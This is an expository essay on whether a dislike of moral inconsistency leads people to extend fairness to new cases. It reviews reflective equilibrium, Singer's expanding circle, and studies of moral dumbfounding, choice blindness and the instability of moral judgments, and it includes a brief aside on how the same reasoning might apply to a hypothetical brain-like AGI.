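# The Pressure for Moral Consistency in Human Reasoning

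## What moral consistency is and why it might extend fairness to new cases

Moral consistency is agreement among a person's moral judgments, principles and conduct. Philosophers and psychologists care about it partly because, if people dislike inconsistency in their moral views, noticing it could lead them to change those views. A person who cares about fairness in one area of life might then come to care about it in others through reflection alone. How strongly people are motivated to be consistent is an empirical question.

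Suppose Anna has spent two weeks on a plan for a client. Her manager rejects it without asking why she designed it that way, and she resents this because she thinks he should at least have heard her out. The same afternoon, she rejects a schedule her assistant has drawn up without asking him anything either, and she feels no unease about it.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Anna shows case-case inconsistency if she concludes that her manager acted wrongly and she did not, though she can see no morally relevant difference between the two episodes. If she also believes that nobody should overrule a colleague without a hearing, her verdict that she did nothing wrong conflicts with that principle. This is case-principle inconsistency, and it would exist even if her manager had treated her perfectly. Anna shows word-deed inconsistency if she admits that the assistant deserved a hearing but keeps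 overruling him without one. Her judgments and her principle then agree, but her conduct conflicts with them.

The first two terms appear in *Inconsistency in moral judgements* (Luptáková, 2025), a doctoral thesis which presented a representative sample of 389 people in the UK with dilemmas about rationing health care. The usual principles for setting health priorities favour the more severely burdened of two equally large groups, and 44 per cent of respondents did not always favour that group. Luptáková counts this as case-principle inconsistency. But the principle belongs to the planners, and respondents have a conflict to resolve through reflection only if they accept it themselves, as Anna accepts hers.

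None of this amounts to a logical contradiction as it stands. "My manager acted wrongly" and "I did not act wrongly" are claims about two different acts, and both could be true. To get a contradiction one has to add two further premises:

- The manager's act was wrong.
- Anna's act was not wrong.
- No morally relevant difference separates the two acts.
- If no morally relevant difference separates two acts, then either both are wrong or neither is.

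These four claims cannot all be true, though any three of them can. Anna therefore has to reject at least one, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Few people would reject the fourth, so she can condemn herself, excuse her manager, or find a difference between the two cases.

A person's moral principles bring her closer to contradicting herself, but only if she holds them without exceptions. "Nobody should ever overrule a colleague unheard" contradicts "I overruled him unheard and did nothing wrong". Most people would add "normally" to the principle, which removes the contradiction. Strictly speaking, conduct can't contradict anything, because an act is not a statement.

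Most of the argument will therefore be about the third premise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the same point about justice in general in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He wrote that the precept "treat like cases alike" remains "an empty form" until someone establishes which resemblances and differences are relevant. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. A law against homicide rightly treats red-haired murderers like any others, but it would be unjust if it treated the sane and the insane alike. Nobody could work out from the precept alone that sanity matters and hair colour doesn't.

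Hart also counted the right to be heard among the requirements of justice, because it helps to ensure that whoever applies a rule applies it impartially. Anna's complaint against her manager therefore rests on a recognized principle. It is less clear whether the assistant has the same complaint against Anna. He may have started last month, the schedule may have been due within the hour, or Anna may be the one blamed if it fails. Some of these may be real differences and others excuses. To tell them apart, Anna needs a view about what hearings are for. The stakes can be much higher. Hart observed that defenders of racial discrimination seldom rejected equal treatment outright. They often claimed instead that the people they excluded lacked some essential human capacity, which let them profess the principle while denying those people its protection.

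### Reflective equilibrium

If Anna wants to sort this out properly, most moral philosophers would recommend that she adjust her principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. The method began in the theory of inductive logic. In 1955 Nelson Goodman asked how anyone could justify a rule for drawing conclusions from past observations. He answered that we test the rule against particular inferences we accept, test those inferences against the rule, and amend whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and, as *Reflective equilibrium* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) records, gave it its name.

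The process starts from what Rawls called considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these are judgments a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Anna's verdicts at five o'clock that afternoon would hardly qualify, since she is still angry about one of the episodes and has an interest in the other. Once she has calmed down, she looks for a principle to cover both. "Overruling someone unheard is wrong" fits her view of the manager but not her view of herself. She could change her view of herself or amend the principle, say by adding "unless the matter is trivial". If she amends it, she has to apply the new version to her manager too. He may well have thought her plan trivial, so the exception that excuses her may also excuse him. Consistency constrains people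 because each change they make to resolve a conflict also affects cases they were not thinking about.

Rawls distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, which tidies up the judgments a person already has, from wide reflective equilibrium, in which the person also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them. In the wide version everything is open to revision, including firm convictions, which are only provisional fixed points, and a person's sense of justice may shift radically. The method favours neither principles nor judgments, and Rawls allowed that one person might have more than one equilibrium available. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives a formal model of the process. The method does not guarantee that anyone's moral concern will widen. It is also a demanding ideal, and Rawls doubted that anyone could ever consider all the principles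 and arguments that the wide version requires. Whether ordinary people reason this way unprompted is a separate question.

### Why many philosophers expect concern to widen

*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) makes the best-known case for expecting moral concern to expand. Singer suggested that reasoning is like stepping onto an escalator whose end is out of sight, because after the first step, how far we travel no longer depends on our will. He used mathematics as his model. People who began by counting had no idea that it would lead to square roots, but once they wanted to share out nuts they had to divide, and when the division left a remainder they would sooner or later discover fractions.

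His account of ethics includes a dispute much like Anna's, also over nuts. A member of an early human group says that she may take nuts others have gathered but nobody may take hers. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without having to explain the difference, but she lives among people who can reason, and they will ask why the two cases differ. "Because these are mine" won't satisfy them. She has to offer a reason that others could accept, such as that great warriors deserve a larger share. That reason may be self-serving, but it commits her to letting anyone who fights as well as she does have as many nuts, and to taking fewer herself if her skill declines.

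Singer extends this reasoning beyond the group. If "it benefits me" cannot justify an act to my neighbours, he asks, why should "it benefits my society" justify an act towards another society? A person who rejects the first reason but accepts the second holds conflicting beliefs, and reasoning beings, insofar as they reason, will not tolerate the conflict. He thought the process would continue until it included every creature that can feel pleasure or pain.

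This argument works well against a bare appeal to "mine" or "ours", but much less well against someone who points to a difference between the cases, as the warrior did. In 1981 Singer had argued that impartial reasoning leads to a single principle, equal consideration of everyone's interests, and that rival principles were only the preferences of those who held them. In an afterword to the 2011 edition he wrote that he no longer believed this argument succeeded. A person could consistently hold, without putting her own interests first, that pushing a stranger to his death is always wrong, however many lives it would save and even if one of them were her own. As an example of what a moral truth might look like, he turned to an axiom of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick: if conduct that is right for me is wrong for someone else, there must be some difference between the two cases besides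 our being different people. This axiom rules out the nut-taker's first answer, but it is very nearly the precept "treat like cases alike", and it needs the same supplement that Hart said the precept needs.

Singer also gave a historical example, which he read as reasoning extending fairness to foreigners, slowly and with setbacks. In many parts of Europe, the law once barred foreigners from inheriting property. The French National Assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the right to foreigners whose own countries let French citizens inherit. France dropped that restriction in 1819, and England followed only in 1870.

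Others tell similar stories about slavery, women's rights and the treatment of gay people. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), an article in the journal *Philosophical Explorations*, includes among them the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, as well as Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, whose "moral consistency reasoning" is the most developed model of how such changes might happen. The article concludes that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Evidence that reasoning caused a historical change would have to show that the people who reasoned were the same people who changed their minds, that the reasoning came first, and that nothing else, such as rising prosperity or pressure to conform, produced both the reasoning and the change. Historical case studies have not shown this. Reasoning may still have caused these changes, but the objection seems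 to apply to the inheritance example too, since trade between countries could have pushed the law in the same direction.

Singer thought that public justification widens a group's shared morality over time, but he never claimed that it changes every member. In any one person, he thought, the wish to be consistent competes with older and often stronger desires. He noted that 94 per cent of people in Britain gave no blood, and that many of them surely reasoned as well as the donors did.

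### The extension argument in five steps

Reflection might lead an individual agent from fairness to new moral conclusions. We can state this hope as a five-step argument, which we call the extension argument.

1. The agent's moral judgments answer to a general norm of fairness.
2. The agent notices that a new case falls under the norm.
3. The agent is moved to remove the conflict between the norm and its present view of the case.
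4. The agent does so by extending the norm to the new case, not by narrowing the norm or dropping it.
5. The new judgment lasts and guides what the agent does.

The most interesting conclusion is that other people's liberty deserves respect. Anna wants to decide how to do her own work, and she believes people should not claim for themselves what they refuse to others. Her assistant wants the same freedom in his work. If all five steps hold, she will come to respect that freedom, even though nobody taught her a principle about liberty and she had no particular concern for his liberty at the start.

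The argument could fail at any point. Anna may resent being overruled without judging it unfair. She may not connect the two episodes, since she was the injured party in one and the busy superior in the other, or she may connect them and not care. If the conflict does bother her, she may decide that only experienced staff are entitled to a hearing, or that her manager was within his rights after all. The second conclusion would make her perfectly consistent but less respectful of liberty than before. Or she may apologise to the assistant and overrule him again a few days later. There is very little evidence about this last possibility. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* found no studies that followed the same people over time to see whether moral beliefs changed by reasoning stay changed.

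Modest doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent. For the whole argument to have even odds, each step would need about an 87 per cent chance of holding.

These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured the probabilities, and the steps are probably not independent. People who are quick to notice an inconsistency may also be more bothered by it, which would raise the overall probability, up to a maximum of 0.8 if all the failures fell on the same occasions. Or the people who are most bothered may try hardest to explain the conflict away, which would lower it. Anna will also get more than one chance. At one in three each time, she would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting through all five steps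 at least once in five occasions, if the occasions were independent. They may well not be, because she can reuse an excuse that worked before.

The same five steps matter for a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks by principles similar to the human brain's. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes (2022) argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives, and that the designers of such a machine would choose its drives by writing its reward function. They might leave out a drive for autonomy, so that the machine never minded being overruled. But if it had somehow acquired a norm of fairness, it might still reason its way to valuing other people's liberty.

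## Judgments people keep when they run out of reasons

The extension argument starts from the claim that moral judgments are based on a general norm. If Anna resents her manager because she believes people deserve a hearing, thinking about that belief could change her view of how she treated her assistant. But if she felt a flash of anger and found the principle afterwards, the principle may have little effect on how she judges other cases. Psychologists who think most moral judgments are quick reactions like this often cite moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgment even though they can't give a reason that supports it.

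### The Julie and Mark interviews

The term "moral dumbfounding" comes from Björklund, Haidt and Murphy's *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), a Lund University psychology report that was never peer reviewed. The researchers interviewed 30 or 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia (later accounts differ). In one of their stories, Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister, decide to have sex while on holiday in France. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. Both enjoy it, they decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret brings them closer. The researchers wrote the story so that nobody is harmed, because they expected Western students to justify their disapproval by pointing to harm.

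The interviewer asked whether the act was OK, asked for reasons, and then argued against whatever the student said. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer brought up the contraception. If a student feared for the pair's feelings, the interviewer replied that no harm had come to them, and if a student called the act disgusting, that this didn't make it wrong. The share of students who said the act was OK rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. The other 68 per cent still judged it wrong, and 23 students said at some point that they thought the act was wrong but couldn't explain why. Thirteen had the same difficulty with an offer of two dollars for their souls, on a sheet of paper marked as having no legal force. Only two had it with the Heinz dilemma, a standard test story about a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife.

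After each task, the students rated how confused, irritated and confident they were, and how much they had relied on gut feeling. Haidt told the philosopher Tamler Sommers (2005) that some students looked puzzled and a little flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that the act was just wrong.

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, built a general theory around findings like these, called the social intuitionist model. On this model, a person who meets a moral situation has an intuition, a judgment that comes with a feeling of good or bad and without any awareness of having weighed anything. She then looks for arguments to support it. Her arguments may set off new intuitions in other people, and so may her disapproval alone. The model also allows her to reason her way to a verdict against her intuition, or to consider the case from another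 side until a different intuition appears, but Haidt thought that people seldom do either on their own. If he is right, Anna is more likely to change her mind because the assistant complains than because she reflects on her own.

The interviews support this theory only if the rebuttals left the students with no reasons for their judgments. If the students privately disbelieved the rebuttals, or had reasons that the rebuttals didn't address, their judgments may still have rested on reasons.

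### Whether the students had reasons after all

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) tested both possibilities in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They first asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of the story were. The students readily accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would escape damage (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

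The researchers then interviewed 28 students much as the Virginia team had. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 19 heard the rebuttals and none changed their verdict. The disapproving students went from choosing about two reasons each from a list to choosing almost none, and 15 of them said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. They showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded, yet all 21 also said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed this out, most said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had assumed they were meant to answer as if no harm could occur.

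In the last study, 53 students judged the story. Four weeks later, they said whether they believed the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone or even if it harms no one. Only 14 students both believed the act was harmless and thought harmless violations acceptable, and only four of those had condemned the siblings. An interviewer then went through the answers with those four. One student withdrew her condemnation, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth stood by everything he had said and couldn't or wouldn't reconcile it. By this count, dumbfounding fell from 68 per cent to one student in 53.

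Judging by these figures, students' verdicts also tended to match their beliefs and principles. Of the 14 students with no apparent reason to condemn the act, 29 per cent condemned it, compared with about 82 per cent of the other 39. Disgust, which is central to Haidt's theory, no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers accounted for whether students thought the relationship would suffer.

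The link could still run backwards, because people who find an act wrong tend to infer that it must have hurt somebody. Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their students may have done so. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) tested whether thoughts of harm affect the verdict by changing what people thought about before they gave one. Some participants read three ways in which Julie and Mark (first cousins in this version) could have caused harm, such as failed contraception. Others read three irrelevant ways in which the holiday could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland. Thinking about possible harm raised the average wrongness rating only slightly, from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale. In an earlier experiment by Stanley and colleagues, disgust tracked condemnation more closely than perceived risk did.

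Reflection can also change people's judgments in more familiar dilemmas. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences.

### Why the two groups get different numbers

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues in Limerick have defended dumbfounding as a real phenomenon, though at lower rates than the Virginia interviews suggested. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, began with new interviews about four stories. Participants admitted having no reason in 17 per cent of cases and fell back on bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" in 9 per cent. The group then moved the test to a computer, where no interviewer could press anyone. After a series of counterarguments,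 participants read a defence of the act and chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with it, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a reason. The second answer drew 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample. Adding people who typed a bare declaration as their reason raised these rates to 32 and 24 per cent.

The higher figures, unlike the lower ones, depend on treating "incest is wrong" as no reason. Royzman and colleagues would call it a clumsily worded principle, and they have some evidence, since the students in their study who wrote such things were also more likely to believe that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself.

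In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues challenged the way their opponents had excluded people, arguing that endorsing a reason doesn't show that the reason produced the judgment. Suppose a man turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach, and he agrees, but the crowd was not why he said no. The group's three online surveys, with 723 participants in all, gave this argument some support. Of the 183 people who answered that there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 98 had also endorsed the norm principle or said they expected harm, so under the 2015 rule they had a reason to condemn an act they did not condemn.

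The Limerick group therefore used a stricter test, counting a reason only if the participant had also written it down unprompted. In the later surveys, the group counted a harm reason only if the participant applied it to other risky activities too. The table shows how many of the people left in the analysis admitted having no reason.

| People left out of the analysis | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
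|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Anyone who endorsed a harm or norm reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Only those who also wrote the reason down | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| As above, but harm reasons count only if applied elsewhere | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

The two groups mostly agree on the raw numbers but disagree about when a person has a reason. Under the 2015 rule, 11 of the 723 people (1.5 per cent) count as dumbfounded. With nobody excluded, the figure is 18 per cent. Both tests for having a reason seem too extreme. One accepts agreement with a reason on a questionnaire, which is too easy. The other requires people to write the reason down unprompted, which is too hard because people can follow a rule they can't state, as speakers do with grammar. None of these percentages measures how many judgments began as intuitions,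 since someone who gives a reason may have made it up a moment earlier.

*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the computer test beyond the West, to 165 students in China, 181 Indians and 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Depending on the story and the sample, between 9 and 38 per cent said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Among people who saw a range of stories, between 39 and 50 per cent gave that answer at least once. Nearly all the participants had links to a university, so the samples don't represent the wider populations well. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants believed the acts were harmless, so the results don't help settle the argument with Royzman and colleagues.

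One result casts doubt on the measure. In the Indian sample, 26 per cent gave the "no reason" answer about a character who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The person pushed dies, which is an obvious reason to disapprove. Many of these participants probably meant that they couldn't answer the defence on the screen, which is much more ordinary than having no reason.

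McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding by the way people learn moral categories. Someone who has often seen others treat a kind of act as wrong comes to classify it that way automatically, whether or not anyone has discussed why. People rarely discuss taboos. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and it did not address the petition's arguments. If this account is right, dumbfounding should be most common for judgments that people have made many times but almost never had to justify.

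### Having no reason is different from being inconsistent

Suppose a student thinks incest is wrong, accepts that Julie and Mark harmed nobody, and can give no other reason for her judgment. Her beliefs are consistent unless she also believes something that rules her judgment out, such as that harmless acts are never wrong, or that nobody should hold a moral view without a reason for it. Anyone who answers "why?" often enough reaches a belief they can't support with a further one, and people who stop at "needless suffering is bad" don't usually seem confused to others. Reflective equilibrium even starts from judgments like these.

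Royzman and colleagues' screening picked out people with this kind of conflict. The four remaining students had said that breaking a norm is wrong only when it harms someone, that Julie and Mark harmed no one, and that Julie and Mark did wrong. One turned out not to disapprove, but the other three showed case-principle inconsistency. The figure of one in 53 therefore measures how many people kept an open contradiction after an interviewer had shown it to them. It is compatible with the 16 and 20 per cent from the computer studies, which measure how many people had run out of things to say.

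People can also be inconsistent about harm by condemning Julie and Mark because they might have got hurt, while approving of other acts that are just as risky. To test for this, McHugh and colleagues' second survey had participants judge two people who do something that could harm either of them, and then say whether boxing is wrong and whether contact sports such as rugby are wrong. Only one of the 111 participants endorsed the harm principle, gave it as a reason and applied it to all three cases.

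The finding is less damning than it sounds because the principle was very broad. Under it, two people act wrongly whenever they do something in which harm may occur. That would make most car journeys wrong, and hardly anyone believes it. A person might object more to risks to a family than to risks of physical injury, or think that sport is worth its injuries. The researchers did not ask participants how risky they thought each activity was or whether they saw a relevant difference between the activities, and they acknowledged that people may hold narrower principles about harm. Stanley and colleagues' own explanation has the same difficulty. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because of the risk he took, but a sober driver also imposes some risk, and the researchers do not specify which risks are wrong to take.

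There is fairly good evidence that a minority of people keep moral judgments they can't defend, though doing so is not inconsistent. The evidence that people treat equally risky acts differently is much weaker. Treating them differently would be inconsistent if people could find no other relevant difference between the acts. People in these studies plainly bring up possible harm in some cases and ignore it in others, but none of the studies matched the cases closely enough to show that they were alike.

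For step 1 of the extension argument, this means that principles have some influence on moral judgments but don't reliably control them. Beliefs about harm and norms predict verdicts, and a reminder of the risks makes verdicts slightly harsher. Stanley and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Tania Lombrozo in which people's acceptance of a moral principle predicted their judgments across a range of dilemmas. But more than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with Julie and Mark had endorsed a reason for condemning them. Someone who sincerely agrees that fairness matters may likewise have reached her view of a particular case without considering fairness. Pointing to the principle then gives her something new to consider but doesn't remove the basis of her view.

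People may well be better at giving reasons for their judgments about fairness than these results suggest, because the studies concentrated on incest and cannibalism, which few people have to argue about. Only two of the Virginia students could not explain their judgment of the Heinz dilemma, which sets property against a life, and in the Indian sample it produced the fewest "no reason" answers of the four stories, at 11 per cent. People quarrel about fairness from childhood and get a lot of practice at saying why something is unfair. Anna can say exactly what was wrong with her manager's behaviour, so her judgment of him is more likely to rest on a principle than a taboo is.

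## Whether people notice their own moral inconsistencies

Anna's view of her manager may rest on a principle about hearings, but that principle can change her view of herself only if she notices that it also covers what she did to her assistant. Noticing this is step 2 of the extension argument.

### Other people's inconsistencies and one's own

*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments in which participants reviewed judgments for consistency. The samples, of 814 and 1,623 people, were representative of the UK population. In both experiments, people recognised inconsistency more often in others' moral judgments than in their own. The same gap appeared for non-moral judgments in the first experiment, so wanting to look like a good person can't be the only cause.

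The second experiment tested three explanations. One was motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants steers her reasoning. People presumably want to be consistent, and may overlook evidence that they aren't. Psychologists often say that people reason this way less when they must account for their judgments to others, so the researchers varied whether participants were accountable. This had no effect on the gap.

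That result is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than it looks, because accountability may not have the effect psychologists expect. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports four preregistered studies of accountability and a self-serving bias, in which people judge someone's moral character more favorably when that person's conduct benefits them. The researchers kept refining the procedure to make participants feel more accountable, but found no consistent evidence that it reduced the bias. People may also bias their reasoning without knowing it, in which case they would see nothing to correct even if they expected to have to explain themselves.

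Participants spent significantly longer on other people's judgments, which may mean they tried harder with them, but the extra time accounted for only a fraction of the gap.

The last explanation was limited insight. A friend who reviews Anna's two verdicts might call them inconsistent only because she doesn't know what difference Anna had in mind. The friend would then find more apparent inconsistencies because she knew less. Luptáková and colleagues reasoned that people in this position would be less confident in their assessments, but found no support for the idea. Confidence is only a rough guide to insight, though, since people can be sure what someone else was thinking and be wrong.

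The gap therefore looks solid, but nobody knows what causes it. The experiments also made the task easier than Anna's in one respect, because they told people to look for inconsistency, whereas nobody has asked Anna whether her verdicts on the two episodes match. However, people may respond to an inconsistency they never report. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), an online study in which people judged equivalent cases twice, found that openly recognising an inconsistency was neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing it.

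### Choice blindness

People can compare two of their moral judgments only if they know what those judgments were. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that people are surprisingly bad at this. They recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave each a questionnaire on a clipboard, with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, for instance whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues in the Swedish news at the time, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

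The researchers borrowed a technique from stage magic. They printed some of the first page's statements on a slip of paper and glued it lightly over the page. When the participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning next to the participant's unchanged ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that states should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to.

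The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. After each answer, the experimenter restated the view ("so you do agree that ...") to rule out mistakes caused by misreading the scale.

Participants corrected 34 per cent of the reversed principles and 49 per cent of the reversed issues on the spot. The figures rise to 44 and 50 per cent when they include people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong, so about half of the reversals went unnoticed. Because each participant had two chances to miss a reversal, a higher share of people, 69 per cent, missed at least one. Those who noticed hardly ever suspected a trick, and usually assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

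Many participants then defended the reversed view. Three raters, who did not know which answers had changed, read transcripts of the explanations and judged which side each one supported. All three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once.

Participants were more likely to notice a reversed statement if they held a strong view on it, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals where they had chosen an end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general did no better than others. Politically active participants were better at noticing reversed statements about current issues than about abstract principles, perhaps because they had argued about those issues before.

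The study suggests that people often can't retrieve an earlier judgment well enough to check a later one against it. If half of the reversals went unnoticed after a few minutes, Anna can hardly count on remembering in June exactly what she thought about hearings in March. The participants may still have had moral views, since they were trusting a form they had filled in themselves a few minutes earlier, which is normally sensible. Missing a reversal is also different from missing a conflict between two judgments one knows one has made.

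The result only partly fits Haidt's theory that moral judgments are quick intuitions. Hall and colleagues say that participants evidently made up reasons after the fact, which supports the theory, but that if people had a gut feeling about each statement, the reversed version should have felt wrong. *A Cognitive Perspective on Moral Judgement*, a thesis that includes a choice-blindness study with moral scenarios, also challenges Haidt, arguing that reasoning can shift moral intuitions fairly easily.

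The Choice Blindness Lab at Lund University has since used similar surveys to study political attitudes, and has also found that people's later preferences change according to what they believe they chose. If moral views change the same way, someone could get rid of a conflict without noticing it, by coming to hold the view she wrongly thinks she expressed.

### Answers that change from week to week

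People also reverse their moral judgments without prompting from an experimenter. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In every dilemma, a character could cause one death to prevent five. For example, one character could make a loud noise that would draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a sixth. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. The researchers changed only the characters' names the second time.

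Forty-nine per cent of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. Fifty-four per cent of participants made at least one. The reversal rate was 8 per cent for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, and 20 per cent for one about someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one.

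Changing one's mind for good reasons is no cause for concern, so the researchers tested whether participants had done so. They invited everyone back for a third round a week later, and 241 people gave usable answers. A reasoned change should last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking also did not predict who would change.

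The researchers also asked participants whether they had changed their minds about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it outside the study. Sixteen per cent said they had. This group accounted for 17 per cent of the changed ratings between the first two rounds and 19 per cent of the reversals, so its members changed their answers hardly more often than other participants did.

Some of the movement may be measurement error. A person who is torn about the shark may choose 3 one week and 5 the next without meaningfully changing her mind. Participants' ratings in the first two rounds had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* suggests that passing influences on single answers mostly average out over several dilemmas. But general convictions don't seem to be much steadier. The paper cites two earlier studies that measured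 how strongly people endorsed fairness as a moral concern, then measured it again later. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.68 in one study and 0.46 in the other.

This kind of drift makes step 2 harder. Someone who judges the same act differently on two occasions, with no new reason, shows the purest form of case-case inconsistency, because the two cases are identical. If she can do that without noticing, a conflict between two merely similar cases will be even easier to miss.

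### Whether training in philosophy helps

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read a pair of moral cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of academics in other fields and people outside universities, even though moral philosophers compare cases for a living and should be better than most people at noticing their own inconsistencies. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the lever case, a bystander can save them by sending the trolley down a side track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save them by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some participants read the lever case first, and others read the footbridge case first.

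The order of the cases affected judgments about pulling the lever more than judgments about pushing the man, and participants who read about the push first were more likely to treat the two cases alike. A wish to be consistent could explain this. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may feel awkward about approving of the lever a minute later, whereas someone who began by approving of the lever apparently feels less pressure to approve of the push. If so, people do notice that two cases are alike when one directly follows the other. But the inconsistency was between what a philosopher said and what she would have said if the order had been reversed, and no participant saw both orders, so none had a contradiction to notice.

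Order also affected which general principles the philosophers later accepted. After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Anyone who accepts the doctrine has a reason to judge the footbridge and lever cases differently. In one comparison, among philosophers who read the lever case first, 54 per cent judged the two cases alike and 62 per cent later endorsed the doctrine. Among those who read the footbridge case first, more judged the cases alike and fewer endorsed the doctrine.

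The philosophers showed this second effect for the doctrine of double effect and for moral luck (whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely), but not for the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the evidence tentative. Where the effect occurs, it undermines step 2, because a person who has just picked a principle to fit her verdicts will find no conflict between them.

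*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a 2015 follow-up by the same researchers, tested whether expertise would help under favorable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions of each case, and made that half wait 15 seconds before answering.

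The researchers also tested the effect of wording. Some participants read that a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts, then chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same two options described by how many people would die. People usually prefer the certain option when the description is about lives saved, and the gamble when it is about deaths.

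The philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to both order and wording, and the fifteen-second delay didn't reduce either effect. The effects were no smaller among participants who already knew the puzzles, said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on the issues. But a philosopher who writes a paper on the trolley problem spends months on it and gets comments from colleagues, and these experiments don't show that such work fails to reduce the effects.

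Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) report the finding closest to Anna's situation. They studied the actor-observer bias, a tendency to judge an act differently depending on whether one imagines oneself or someone else doing it. Philosophers showed a bias about as large as other people's, but in the opposite direction.

Philosophers reason better than other people in some ways. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Those problems may be easier to get right because anyone who checks the sum will find the mistake. A philosopher rechecking her verdict on the lever has no similar way to discover that it depended on what she read first.

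### Reasoning as a social tool

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory that would explain why people are worse at checking their own reasoning than other people's. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. People give reasons to justify themselves and persuade others, and they evaluate other people's reasons to decide whether to be persuaded. When giving reasons, they favour their own side and don't look very hard for flaws, because offering the first plausible reason and waiting for an objection takes less effort than anticipating every objection. They have to be more demanding when they evaluate other people's reasons, or anyone could mislead them. On this account, people mostly rely on critics to find their inconsistencies.

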